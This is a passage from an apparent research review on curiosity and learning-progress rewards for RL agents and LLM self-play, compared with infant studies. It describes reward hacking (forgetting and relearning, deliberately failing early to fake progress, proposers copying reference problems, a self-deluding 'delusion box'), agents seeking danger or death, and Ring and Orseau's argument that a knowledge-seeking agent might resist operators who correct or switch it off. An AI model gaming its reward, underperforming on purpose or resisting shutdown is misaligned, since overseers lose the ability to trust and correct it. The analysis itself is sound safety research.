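| Agreement and own answers, with filter | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Agreement and own answers, no filter | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the filter, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details such as the order in which the computer stored items. The solver could not learn from these programs even when Python supplied the answers. Under the agreement reward, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the filter let through even 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, well before test scores fell.

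Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried could replace the filter. Their proposer's reward was 1 − p even at p = 0, so it was highest for impossible tasks, which get no reward in Absolute Zero. Turning off the filter also let in programs that crashed. The experiment shows how much a filter matters, but the researchers did not test whether a reward for learning progress could replace it.

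Arbitrary rewards can directly harm a solver's performance. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), a solver rewarded by coin flip ended up getting almost no answers right on mathematics benchmarks.

Some systems are designed to avoid questions with arbitrary answers. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question for it, which must then pass format rules and a retrieval check. *SWE-growth* (2026) selects programming tasks that a stronger teacher model solves more often than the student does. A teacher has no advantage on a coin flip, so the expected gap between their success rates on an arbitrary question is zero. But the system measures this gap with only four or eight attempts per model. With eight attempts each, the measured gap on a coin-flip question has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so some of these questions would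 pass by luck. The method also excludes any task the teacher cannot solve.

Tasks can be useless even when every solution is checked perfectly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) train models to write and prove theorems in Lean, where a computer verifies every proof. Their difficulty reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. In long runs, the theorem-writer learned to produce needlessly complicated statements. More than 80 per cent of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", and they did little to help the solver with its real targets.

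Bailey and colleagues fixed this by having a third model, the Guide, score how relevant and clearly stated each theorem was, and multiplying the difficulty reward by that score. The full system's projected limit was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. People still had to judge quality, since the team read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions until it gave flawed theorems lower scores.

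### Selecting tasks by learning progress

A solver's success rate on arbitrary questions never improves, so a reward for learning progress should avoid them without a filter. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, apply this idea to a language-model agent that chooses among goals in a text-based world. A separately trained version of the same model predicts the agent's chance of success, C, at each goal g. The estimated progress is

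progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|

The agent chooses goals in proportion to this estimate, except for a share it picks at random, which falls to 20 per cent during training. Because the estimate is an absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The predictor represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so practising one goal updates the estimates for related ones, and the agent does not have to retest every goal. Of the methods Gaven and colleagues compared, only MAGELLAN let the agent master every goal without experts first sorting the goals into groups.

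When success depends on chance, using the absolute value of the change in success rate can make random variation look like progress. Suppose a simpler system compares the last 25 attempts with the 25 before them. On a goal with a constant 50 per cent success rate, the two averages will differ by about 11 percentage points on average by chance. Positive and negative differences would cancel over time if the system did not take their absolute values. This false progress is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so it is greatest at 50 per cent. MAGELLAN pools related goals, which should reduce the error but may not remove it.

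Measuring a solver's progress directly takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* describes an earlier method, SOAR, that trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on a separate set. In a reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of processor time, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay*'s own method took 95 hours. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reduces computation further by predicting a task's difficulty from a model's internal activity, so the solver doesn't have to attempt the task, but the proposer can then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

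*CompassPlay* predicts progress by comparing the gradient from the new task with the gradient that would improve the solver's answers to a fixed set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Two tasks with the same success rate can therefore earn different rewards. Questions with arbitrary answers should earn little on average, because training on them should not push the solver consistently in the useful direction.

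This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The programming gain is about three and a half times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only one and a half times, and the method had additional help from 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. In theorem proving, the proposer could see the reference problem and learned to copy it. Near-copies made up 96 per cent of eligible theorems by iteration 75. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty.

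### Curiosity bonuses for answers

Other methods reward unusual answers and leave the choice of problems alone. Dai and colleagues cap their bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so the limit depends on whether the answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the fraction is one third, a correct answer can earn a bonus of at most 1/3, and a wrong answer earns none, however unusual it is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable steps within an answer and adds a penalty to keep a few very rare words from dominating the total.

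Novelty bonuses are harder to compute for language than for a small maze. Plain visit counts fail, as they do in video games, and prediction-error rewards and random network distillation need extra networks that are awkward to add to a large model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates a bonus from the model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces while processing text. A designer can then reward answers that differ from earlier ones in content, not just wording. But a model can produce endless unusual nonsense, so the designer still needs a reliable way to check the answers.

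### Links to research on children

Gaven and colleagues draw on developmental research, citing Berlyne's work on curiosity, computer models of infant development and the monster game that Ten and colleagues used with adults. Bae and colleagues cite the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks that a child can manage only with help.

The designers of the two best-known systems drew on other sources. Zhao and colleagues base their reward on earlier findings about task difficulty in language-model training and on research into automatically generated training environments. Huang and colleagues justify theirs with the inequality from Bae and colleagues, so its connection to developmental psychology is at most indirect. Bailey and colleagues trace their approach to earlier AI systems in which one agent sets goals for another.

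A 50 per cent success rate corresponds to a surprisal of 1 bit, which is close to some estimates of the level infants prefer to watch. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 50 per cent figure comes from maximising the variance of a reward with two possible values. The infants in those studies also had no control over how predictable the next event would be, whereas a proposer can keep writing questions at whatever success rate brings it the most reward.

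## How a learning-progress reward can be exploited or cause harm

A learning-progress reward passes the noise and mastery tests if the agent measures its progress accurately. It can still fail the knowledge test, because the agent may find ways to reduce its error repeatedly without gaining knowledge. It can also fail the conduct test, because the agent may learn a great deal from a destructive act.

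### The forgetting cycle

Neural networks often lose old skills while they train on new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an agent practises predicting how a door behaves until its error falls from 1.0 to 0.1. If its reward is the fall in log error, it receives ln(1.0/0.1), or about 2.3. It then trains on other things, and its error on the door drifts back to 1.0. When it relearns the door, it knows no more than it did before. Its total reward for forgetting and relearning depends on how the formula treats the rise in error.

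| Treatment of the rise in error | Reward on return | Reward for relearning | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted in full | −2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Negative rewards set to zero | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Missed, because no record of the low error survives | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Counted as progress (absolute value) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

If the formula subtracts the full rise in error from forgetting, the rewards always add up to the starting log error minus the final one, however often the agent forgets in between. But this requires a lasting record of how low the error once was. The error model in Hou and colleagues' Learning Progress Monitoring trains on only about 100 recent errors. After a long absence, none of those come from the door, so the model may no longer predict the low error. However, their dynamics model trains on a memory of everything the agent has observed, which should prevent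 much of the forgetting. Kim and colleagues compare the current model with a running average of past models. If the agent returns before the average has lost the old skill, it loses reward, but after a long enough absence it can earn the reward again.

An agent could also increase its reward by choosing when to look. Learning Progress Monitoring compares every look between two updates with the same outdated prediction. An agent that looked once while its error was high and ten times after the error had fallen would lose 2.3 in reward on the first look and gain a total of 23 on the other ten.

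The cycle is worth more the faster the agent forgets. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no penalty for forgetting, relearning the door every 100 steps is worth 2.3 / (1 − 0.99^100), or 3.6, compared with 2.3 for learning it once. Relearning it every 10 steps is worth 24. If the curiosity reward has a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier maze, the cycle is worth more than walking to the exit if the agent can relearn the door at least once every 26 steps.

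The best target would therefore be a skill that the agent both learns and loses quickly. Such skills may well exist. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Speckmann, 2025) found asymmetries between tasks in learning and retention when agents learned several small grid-world tasks. People forget more slowly after each repetition. If agents do too, the cycle of forgetting and relearning would gradually yield less reward.

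Nobody seems to have observed an agent forgetting in order to earn a progress reward. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes cycles of forgetting and recovery in a related setting, where a teaching program used learning progress to choose an agent's training tasks in the game Minecraft. When the program counted only improvements, the number of items the agent could find repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered. The program would begin choosing a surface item such as a sapling more often, so the agent spent more time above ground and got better at finding other surface items. Those improvements led the program to choose even more surface tasks, and the agent forgot how to find things underground. The cycles disappeared when the program also counted losses, because it then returned to underground tasks as soon as performance on them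 began to fall.

*TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for teaching programs, includes a harsher test in which the student is reset and must relearn everything. A program based on absolute learning progress helped the student recover quickly and keep improving, while two others never got it back to its earlier level. A fourth program, which does not measure learning progress, also succeeded.

Counting losses as well as gains is therefore a good way to choose tasks, but it would be a bad reward. The teaching program does not benefit when the student forgets, whereas an agent rewarded for the absolute change would earn 4.6 each time it forgot and relearned a task.

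### Endless trivia and deliberately slow learning

An agent can also keep making real progress on things that don't matter. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so no noise filter would stop the agent.

The researchers tested this problem in a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. A teaching program that used only learning progress did worse than one that also used a language model's judgement of which tasks were interesting. This result shows that learning progress does not filter out trivia. Because the researchers added the boring tasks deliberately, we can't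 tell from it how often trivia would be a problem elsewhere.

*Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (Scheler, Niehues and Klink, 2023) offers some evidence that teaching programs based on absolute learning progress waste computation on repeating behaviour the agent has already learned, even in tasks that weren't designed as distractions. A modified program performed about as well as the original in three environments and reached that performance faster in two of them.

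Some progress rewards use the logarithm of the error, which makes trivia more attractive. A fall in error from 0.001 to 0.0001 earns the same reward, 2.3, as a fall from 1.0 to 0.1, even though in the first case the agent could already predict the outcome almost perfectly. Generalisation makes trivia less attractive, because a model that has seen a hundred arrangements of silverware may predict the next one without practice, leaving no progress to reward.

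Generalisation cannot help with facts that have no pattern. Suppose an agent shuffles a pack of cards and reads through it several times. The first reading is unpredictable, but the order stays fixed, so the agent can memorise it, and its total surprisal falls from about 226 bits to nearly zero. If the reward treats every order as a new situation, shuffling again doesn't offset the reward for memorising the last order, so the agent can keep earning reward indefinitely by memorising useless information. This is a theoretical argument rather than an experimental result, but it requires only a model that memorises and an agent that can shuffle.

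Deliberately slow learning is also only a theoretical concern, and simple versions of it lower the agent's discounted reward. If the total reward for learning the door is 2.3, discounting reduces it to 2.2 when it is spread evenly over 10 steps and to 1.5 when it is spread over 100.

The risk is greater if progress means a rising success rate, because an agent can fail on purpose. An agent that can win 90 per cent of its games from the start has almost no progress to make. If it deliberately wins only 10 per cent of its early games, it can later appear to have improved by 80 percentage points. Subtracting reward for drops in performance does not prevent this, because the agent's measured performance never falls. To find this strategy, the agent would have to discover over many tasks that a poor start leads to more reward. Progress in prediction is harder to fake this way if the predictions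 come from a separate model trained only for accuracy, although the agent can still influence that model through the data it collects.

### Danger and death in curious agents

Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation contains the clearest observation of curious agents seeking danger. Their method rewards an agent for observations unlike those it has trained on. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began to interact repeatedly with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar. Burda and colleagues suggest that the reward stays high because these situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience.

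A record of the reward during one game fits this explanation. The team labelled many of its spikes. Four coincided with the agent losing a life and eight with it narrowly escaping an enemy. A near miss can reward such an agent as much as picking up a new object.

A learning-progress reward should fade once the agent can predict the skull's movements, so it might not produce this habit. But in the nearest comparison, a test with deadly lava, Hou and colleagues found no clear difference between rewarding progress and rewarding error. Either way, the agent would still have to approach each new hazard to learn about it.

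The agents in the large-scale study avoided dying only because death returned them to a familiar starting point. Burda and colleagues describe death as "just another transition" for such agents. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of gaps with the full wall. If every new game began in an unfamiliar place, the same reward could encourage an agent to die.

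Researchers can count curiosity rewards only until a game ends or let them continue into the next game. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues deliberately let them continue, arguing that an agent whose curiosity reward stops at death may be too cautious. They compare the situation to a player attempting a difficult jump towards a secret room, for whom the real penalty for failing is having to replay the beginning. Agents whose curiosity rewards continued explored more rooms, and one found 21.

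An agent can take more risks if it keeps earning curiosity rewards after it dies. Suppose it can stay where it is and earn a curiosity reward worth 10, or attempt a jump that kills it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to rewards worth 20. If rewards stop at death, jumping is worth 8, so the agent should stay. Suppose instead that the agent restarts after dying and needs 100 steps without reward to get back to its old position. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 10 available there is worth 3.7 at the moment of death. This raises the value of jumping to 10.2, so the agent should jump.

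Burda and colleagues counted task reward only up to the agent's death, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose to restart, and repeat this forever.

These habits could be dangerous in an agent that moves from a simulator to a real machine, because a robot that drives off a roof can't be reset like a simulation. A reward for progress already made may not discourage fatal acts, even though a destroyed agent learns nothing more, because a fatal act can still produce measurable progress when many copies train together. In both studies, the team typically trained on 128 copies of a game at once. When one copy dies, the shared network can learn from its death while the others go on playing.

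Harm to others is a separate problem because it need not interrupt the agent's learning. An agent that plans ahead may avoid permanently breaking an object if it expects to learn more by studying it intact. But it has no such reason to leave a sealed package closed if looking inside would teach it more, even if the package belongs to someone else.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied idealised agents that measure their learning perfectly, and this work is fairly closely linked to practical rewards. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, suggests that learning progress copes with randomness because it is theoretically connected to expected information gain. It adds that information gain is still hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks.

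*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent begins with a prior probability for every environment that a computer program could generate, and it chooses actions it expects to rule out as many of these environments as possible. The original version assumed that the true environment contained no randomness. Under that assumption, every toss of a fair coin seems to rule out about half of the remaining environments, so the agent could watch a random source such as static forever.

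In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter solved this by including random environments among the possibilities their agent considers. The agent maximises expected information gain, so it loses interest in a coin once it is confident that the coin is fair. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, put a source of random observations next to the starting point in a grid world. Two agents that sought entropy watched it constantly, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally.

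Such an agent also resists a more general form of cheating. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. If its normal rewards average 0.5, it does this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that wants to predict correctly uses the box to show itself something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Orseau explained in a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent cannot put new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would put there.

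This argument assumes perfect memory. An agent that forgets can hide something from itself and learn it again, which is all the forgetting cycle requires. The ideal agent also earns no reward from the shuffled cards, because it can treat their order as the result of a random process it already understands. A neural network, however, gets better at predicting the cards as it memorises them.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions might enter a trap where every observation was the same, since it could then predict everything. A knowledge-seeking agent would get no reward there, because it would have nothing more to learn. But this protects only the agent's future learning, and the agent can avoid only those traps it has some reason to expect.

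The same motive could make the agent harder to control. Ring and Orseau considered environments that can rewrite the agent's program, and concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent must prevent such changes to keep choosing its actions intelligently. The environment includes any operator who wants to correct the agent or switch it off, so the agent might resist the operator too. Ring and Orseau nevertheless suggest that this type of agent may suit general artificial intelligence best, because it was the only one of the four types they considered that behaved as designed. That is a reason to expect the agent to seek knowledge, but it does not show that an agent should be designed to seek knowledge at any cost.

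### Exploring enough to be destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents with a very strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality explore too much to survive. Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, since it only has to do as well as anyone could in the trap.

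The theorem concerns an environment that never restarts. It also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost maximal rewards forever.

The central step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has pulled a lever nine times and nothing has happened. One possible environment behaves like the real one until the tenth pull, then provides maximum reward forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it can't tell the two environments apart, and it would fall far short of the best possible result in the second. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to pull again. The same argument applies after ten pulls, after a thousand, and to any sequence of actions that a program could specify. The argument needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent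 already receiving nearly the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the lever.

Suppose one of these sequences has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, and the opportunity keeps coming back. The agent then has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, destruction is certain. Otherwise, the opportunity must eventually disappear. In that case, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way to get itself destroyed must have lost most of its power to act. They note that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had that power.

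The theorem holds for any event, not just the agent's destruction. For example, the agent would either seriously injure a person or become unable to do so. A slightly weaker version holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

Curiosity that fades does not avoid the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq has a finite amount to learn, so its exploration rate falls to zero, but the theorem still applies to it. An agent can make infinitely many attempts even as its exploration rate falls to zero. If the chance of trying something at step t is 1/t, the expected number of attempts is about 14 in the first million steps and 28 in the first trillion, and it grows without limit. If the chance is 1/t², the expected number stays below 1.65.

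Cohen and colleagues also ran Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The agents explored until they fell into traps. All three did worse than an agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were. The results are averages over 20 runs, and the agents could only approximate their ideal plans.

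The theorem rules out a guarantee that an agent will both find the best course of action everywhere and stay safe while looking for it. It does not prove that an agent with a learning-progress reward will destroy itself. No practical agent has a guarantee covering every computable environment, and one that stops exploring when its predictions stop improving may never try the fatal sequence. The theorem also gives no time limit, so destruction could come after the agent's useful working life.

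An obvious response is to require less exploration. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises the reward it expects under its current beliefs, and it may decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always yields 0.5. The other yields nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50 per cent chance that it never starts working. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever work is 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying it.

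A reader made this reply in an online discussion of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Cohen answered that almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly, but nothing ensures that it strikes the right balance. Another reader objected that people do not need to test everything, because they know that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection is a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to agents with extensive prior knowledge, but it is weaker for agents that start with very little, as they usually do in experiments on curiosity rewards.

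A third reader pointed out that toddlers would also get into serious danger if adults let them explore freely. The paper compares parenting to making a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible mistakes, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Infants in looking studies are even more protected. The babies Kidd and colleagues tested watched a screen from a parent's lap, so their attention doesn't show how infants weigh information against danger.

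## Limits on exploration from outside the curiosity reward

Babies who cannot yet crawl can explore only what adults put within reach. Once babies can crawl, adults have to protect them in other ways. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports that mothers said new crawlers would plunge off a bed, a changing table or even a staircase if nobody watched them closely. Engineers can also limit an agent's exploration without changing how it measures novelty or learning. They can reduce the weight of its curiosity reward, cancel the reward's lasting effects, forbid some actions or let a mentor decide.

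### Infants at the edge of a drop

In 1985, James Sorce and colleagues tested whether one-year-olds use their mothers' expressions to judge danger. The infants, all crawlers, sat at the edge of a "visual cliff", an apparent 30-centimetre drop under strong glass, while their mothers stood on the far side and posed a happy or a fearful face. Of the infants whose mothers looked happy, 74 per cent crossed, while none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did (recounted in Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, *Decisions at the Brink*, 2016).

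However, 11 of those 17 infants went over the edge onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen at a real drop. About 40 per cent of the infants tested did not complete the study, perhaps because a frozen expression upset them. Most infants did not look at their mother before crossing.

Infants seem to pay less attention to adults' expressions when they feel sure of themselves. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version of the experiment with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly three quarters of the infants did not look to their caregiver for advice, and those who looked and saw a fearful face crossed anyway. Researchers disagree about why infants look to adults in uncertain situations. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* notes that infants may be seeking comfort rather than information.

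Karasik and colleagues used a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch the infant. They first found the largest drop each infant could manage in at least two of three attempts. Mothers then encouraged or discouraged their infants at drops below, at and above this limit, using whatever words, gestures and expressions came naturally.

| Group | Infants | Average limit |
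|---|---|---|
| Experienced crawlers, 12 months | 11 | 12.0 cm |
| New walkers, 12 months | 10 | 5.4 cm |
| Experienced walkers, 18 months | 9 | 16.1 cm |

The experienced walkers followed their mothers' advice only at the limit of their ability, where they could not easily tell whether they would succeed. The crawlers also followed it at somewhat smaller drops. Both groups rarely tried to crawl or walk over a drop well beyond their ability, even when their mothers encouraged them.

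The new walkers were much less careful. They tried to walk over the 90-centimetre drop on 45 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30 per cent when their mothers told them not to. At a drop six centimetres beyond their limit, the figures were 55 and 64 per cent. With ten infants and at most two trials per condition, the small rise when mothers discouraged them at the smaller drop is probably due to chance. But the new walkers clearly took serious risks despite their mothers' warnings.

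The infants had noticed the warnings, since those in all three groups waited almost twice as long at the edge when their mothers discouraged them. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the new walkers did not realise that they didn't know what to do. In earlier experiments on slopes, 18-month-olds wearing slippery shoes did realise this, and began to follow their mothers' advice on shallow slopes they would normally have judged for themselves.

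### Learning from another person's surprise

An infant can also learn from an adult's reaction to something the infant has not yet seen. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter showed each infant a box in which 95 per cent of the visible balls were one colour, then covered her own eyes and appeared to draw one ball. She peeked at it and looked either surprised or mildly pleased before showing it to the infant.

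Infants normally look longer at a ball of the rare colour. If they take the experimenter's surprise as evidence that she has drawn one, this preference should shrink or reverse. A calculation shows why. Suppose the box is mostly red, and the experimenter looks surprised at 90 per cent of white balls and 5 per cent of red ones. Before she peeks, a white ball has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 4.3 bits. After she looks surprised, its probability is

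0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49

The red and white balls now each have a surprisal of about 1 bit. If her expression were a more reliable clue, the red ball would be more surprising than the white one.

In the first experiment, with 28 infants, the usual preference appeared after an unsurprised expression but not after a surprised one. Wu and colleagues then tested two groups of 64 infants, one starting with surprised expressions and the other with unsurprised ones. The first trials showed the same pattern. Over all four trials, however, only the group that started with unsurprised expressions showed a reversal, and it was small (0.28 standard deviations, p = 0.036). The other group didn't show even the usual preference after an unsurprised expression. Wu and colleagues suspect that a surprised face early in the session drew so much attention that it disrupted the later trials.

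The infants may have changed their prediction before they saw the ball, or they may have noticed afterwards that the ball did not match the experimenter's expression. Wu and colleagues consider the first explanation more likely but cannot rule out the second. If the first is right, another person's reaction can reduce an event's surprisal before the infant sees it. An artificial agent with access to such reactions could learn about some events without causing them.

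Like the earlier looking studies, this experiment exposed infants to almost no risk. The new walkers' behaviour shows why such findings do not transfer directly to action. They took longer when their mothers warned them, but then often stepped off anyway. Even in studies where infants act, such as Stahl and Feigenson's test of how they play with surprising toys, adults choose objects that are safe to bang and drop. An engineer who copies infants' curiosity therefore also has to replace the protection that adults provide.

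### Reducing the weight of curiosity over time

The simplest limit is to lower β, the weight of the curiosity reward, as training goes on. Once β reaches zero, the agent trains only on the task reward and no longer gets a curiosity reward for staying near a source of noise.

In the earlier maze with a coin by the entrance, an agent rewarded for surprisal prefers the coin to the exit until β falls below 0.01. If β starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero halfway through training, the agent has an incentive to keep tossing the coin until β passes 0.01, when 45 per cent of training is over. If the agent has not found the exit by the time β reaches zero, it gets no more help from then on than an agent that never had a curiosity reward.

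*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a schedule in Montezuma's Revenge, reducing the weight of a random network distillation reward from 1 to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. In this game, the agents apparently still needed curiosity to keep reaching rewards they had already found.

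The good early scores suggest that the usual weight of 1 was too high. Forbes and colleagues also found that agents learned faster when they halved the starting weight in a related method that did not remove curiosity. Some of the benefit of a declining weight may therefore come from passing through a better value on the way down.

A designer who reduces the curiosity reward on a schedule has to know roughly how long exploration will take. If the reward shrinks too fast, the agent stops exploring before it solves the task, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent wastes training on distractions. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may also meet a new problem when it has no curiosity left. The schedule does little for safety during training, because curiosity is strongest at the beginning, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous.

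A 2022 method by Chen and others, described by Forbes and colleagues, instead adjusts the weight β automatically, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it when the agent does not. The designer no longer has to choose a schedule, but the method requires extra networks and does not guarantee that the curiosity reward leaves the best policy for the task unchanged.

### A bonus that cannot pay for going in circles

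In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that does provide this guarantee. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. An agent that moves from s to a new state s′ receives

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential but has to pay it back when it returns.

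Suppose rooms A, B and C have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and γ is 0.9. The agent walks from A to B to C and back to A.

| Move | Bonus | Value at the start of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.63 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 | −1.70 |
| Total | | −0.27 |

If the agent repeats the loop forever, the total is −0.27 / (1 − 0.9³), or −1. Standing still in A forever also totals −1, because the agent loses 0.1 at every step, and walking to C and staying there gives the same total. Every endless course of action that starts in A totals −Φ(A), so the bonus cannot change which one is best. Without the deduction on the way back to A, the agent would gain 1.43 on each loop and could increase its total by walking in circles. The simulated cyclist's reward had this fault because it included no penalty for riding away from the goal.

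A curiosity reward usually does not fit this formula, because it depends on everything the agent has seen and not just on two successive states. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by settling the account at the end of each episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. The agent receives its curiosity rewards as usual until the last step. It then loses their full total, with each reward scaled up to cancel the effect of discounting:

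final deduction = F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ

Here F₀ is the curiosity reward at the first step, and N is the number of steps in the episode.

Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged if episodes end and if the curiosity reward at each step does not depend on what the agent does later. Prediction-error rewards and random network distillation meet the second condition, but empowerment does not, because it depends partly on future actions.

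The rewards can help even if they always cancel, because a learning agent takes a long time to connect a deduction at the end of an episode with something it did near the beginning. Until it does, the rewards still draw it towards unfamiliar places. The method therefore works only while the agent has not fully learned how its reward works. An agent that planned well enough to foresee the deduction would have no incentive to explore for the bonus. Forbes and colleagues report a mild version of this problem, in which an agent in a simple environment may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task.

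The test environment was a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The curiosity reward was a novelty bonus based on visits during the episode. The table gives results for the strongest bonus tested.

| Reward | Training steps before the agent solved the task reliably | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus with final deduction, adjusted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
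| Ordinary novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Novelty bonus with final deduction, unadjusted | never | – |
| No novelty bonus | never | – |

The adjustment subtracts the average bonus at every step, so the final deduction is close to zero on average. Without the adjustment, the agent receives a large penalty whenever an episode ends. Because reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can at first learn to avoid the goal.

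With the weakest bonus, the ordinary version learned slightly faster than the adjusted one. The agent without any bonus also eventually found the shortest routes. So the deduction helped most where the ordinary bonus most distorted the agent's behaviour.

### When episodes are long

In the 2025 experiments by Forbes and colleagues, agents using the same method never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, with or without the adjustment. The cause is that the final deduction grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps but about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Penalties this large overwhelm everything else the agent is learning.

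A second version from 2024 deducts each curiosity reward after a fixed delay instead of at the end. In the key-and-door task, Forbes and colleagues found that it also led to better final policies than the ordinary bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best delay was a single step, so the agent lost each reward almost as soon as it got it. Agents using this version scored significantly lower than those using ordinary random network distillation.

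The 2025 method instead leaves the curiosity reward unchanged unless it would lead the agent to choose an action that is worse for the task. The agent separately estimates the task reward and the curiosity reward it can expect. Suppose walking to the exit is worth 1 in task reward and 0.2 in curiosity, while stopping to toss a coin first is worth 0.9 in task reward and 5 in curiosity. An ordinary agent would add the two rewards for each action, compare 1.2 with 5.9, and toss the coin. The new method reduces the coin's curiosity value to just under 0.3, so tossing the coin is worth slightly less than 1.2 and the agent walks to the exit.

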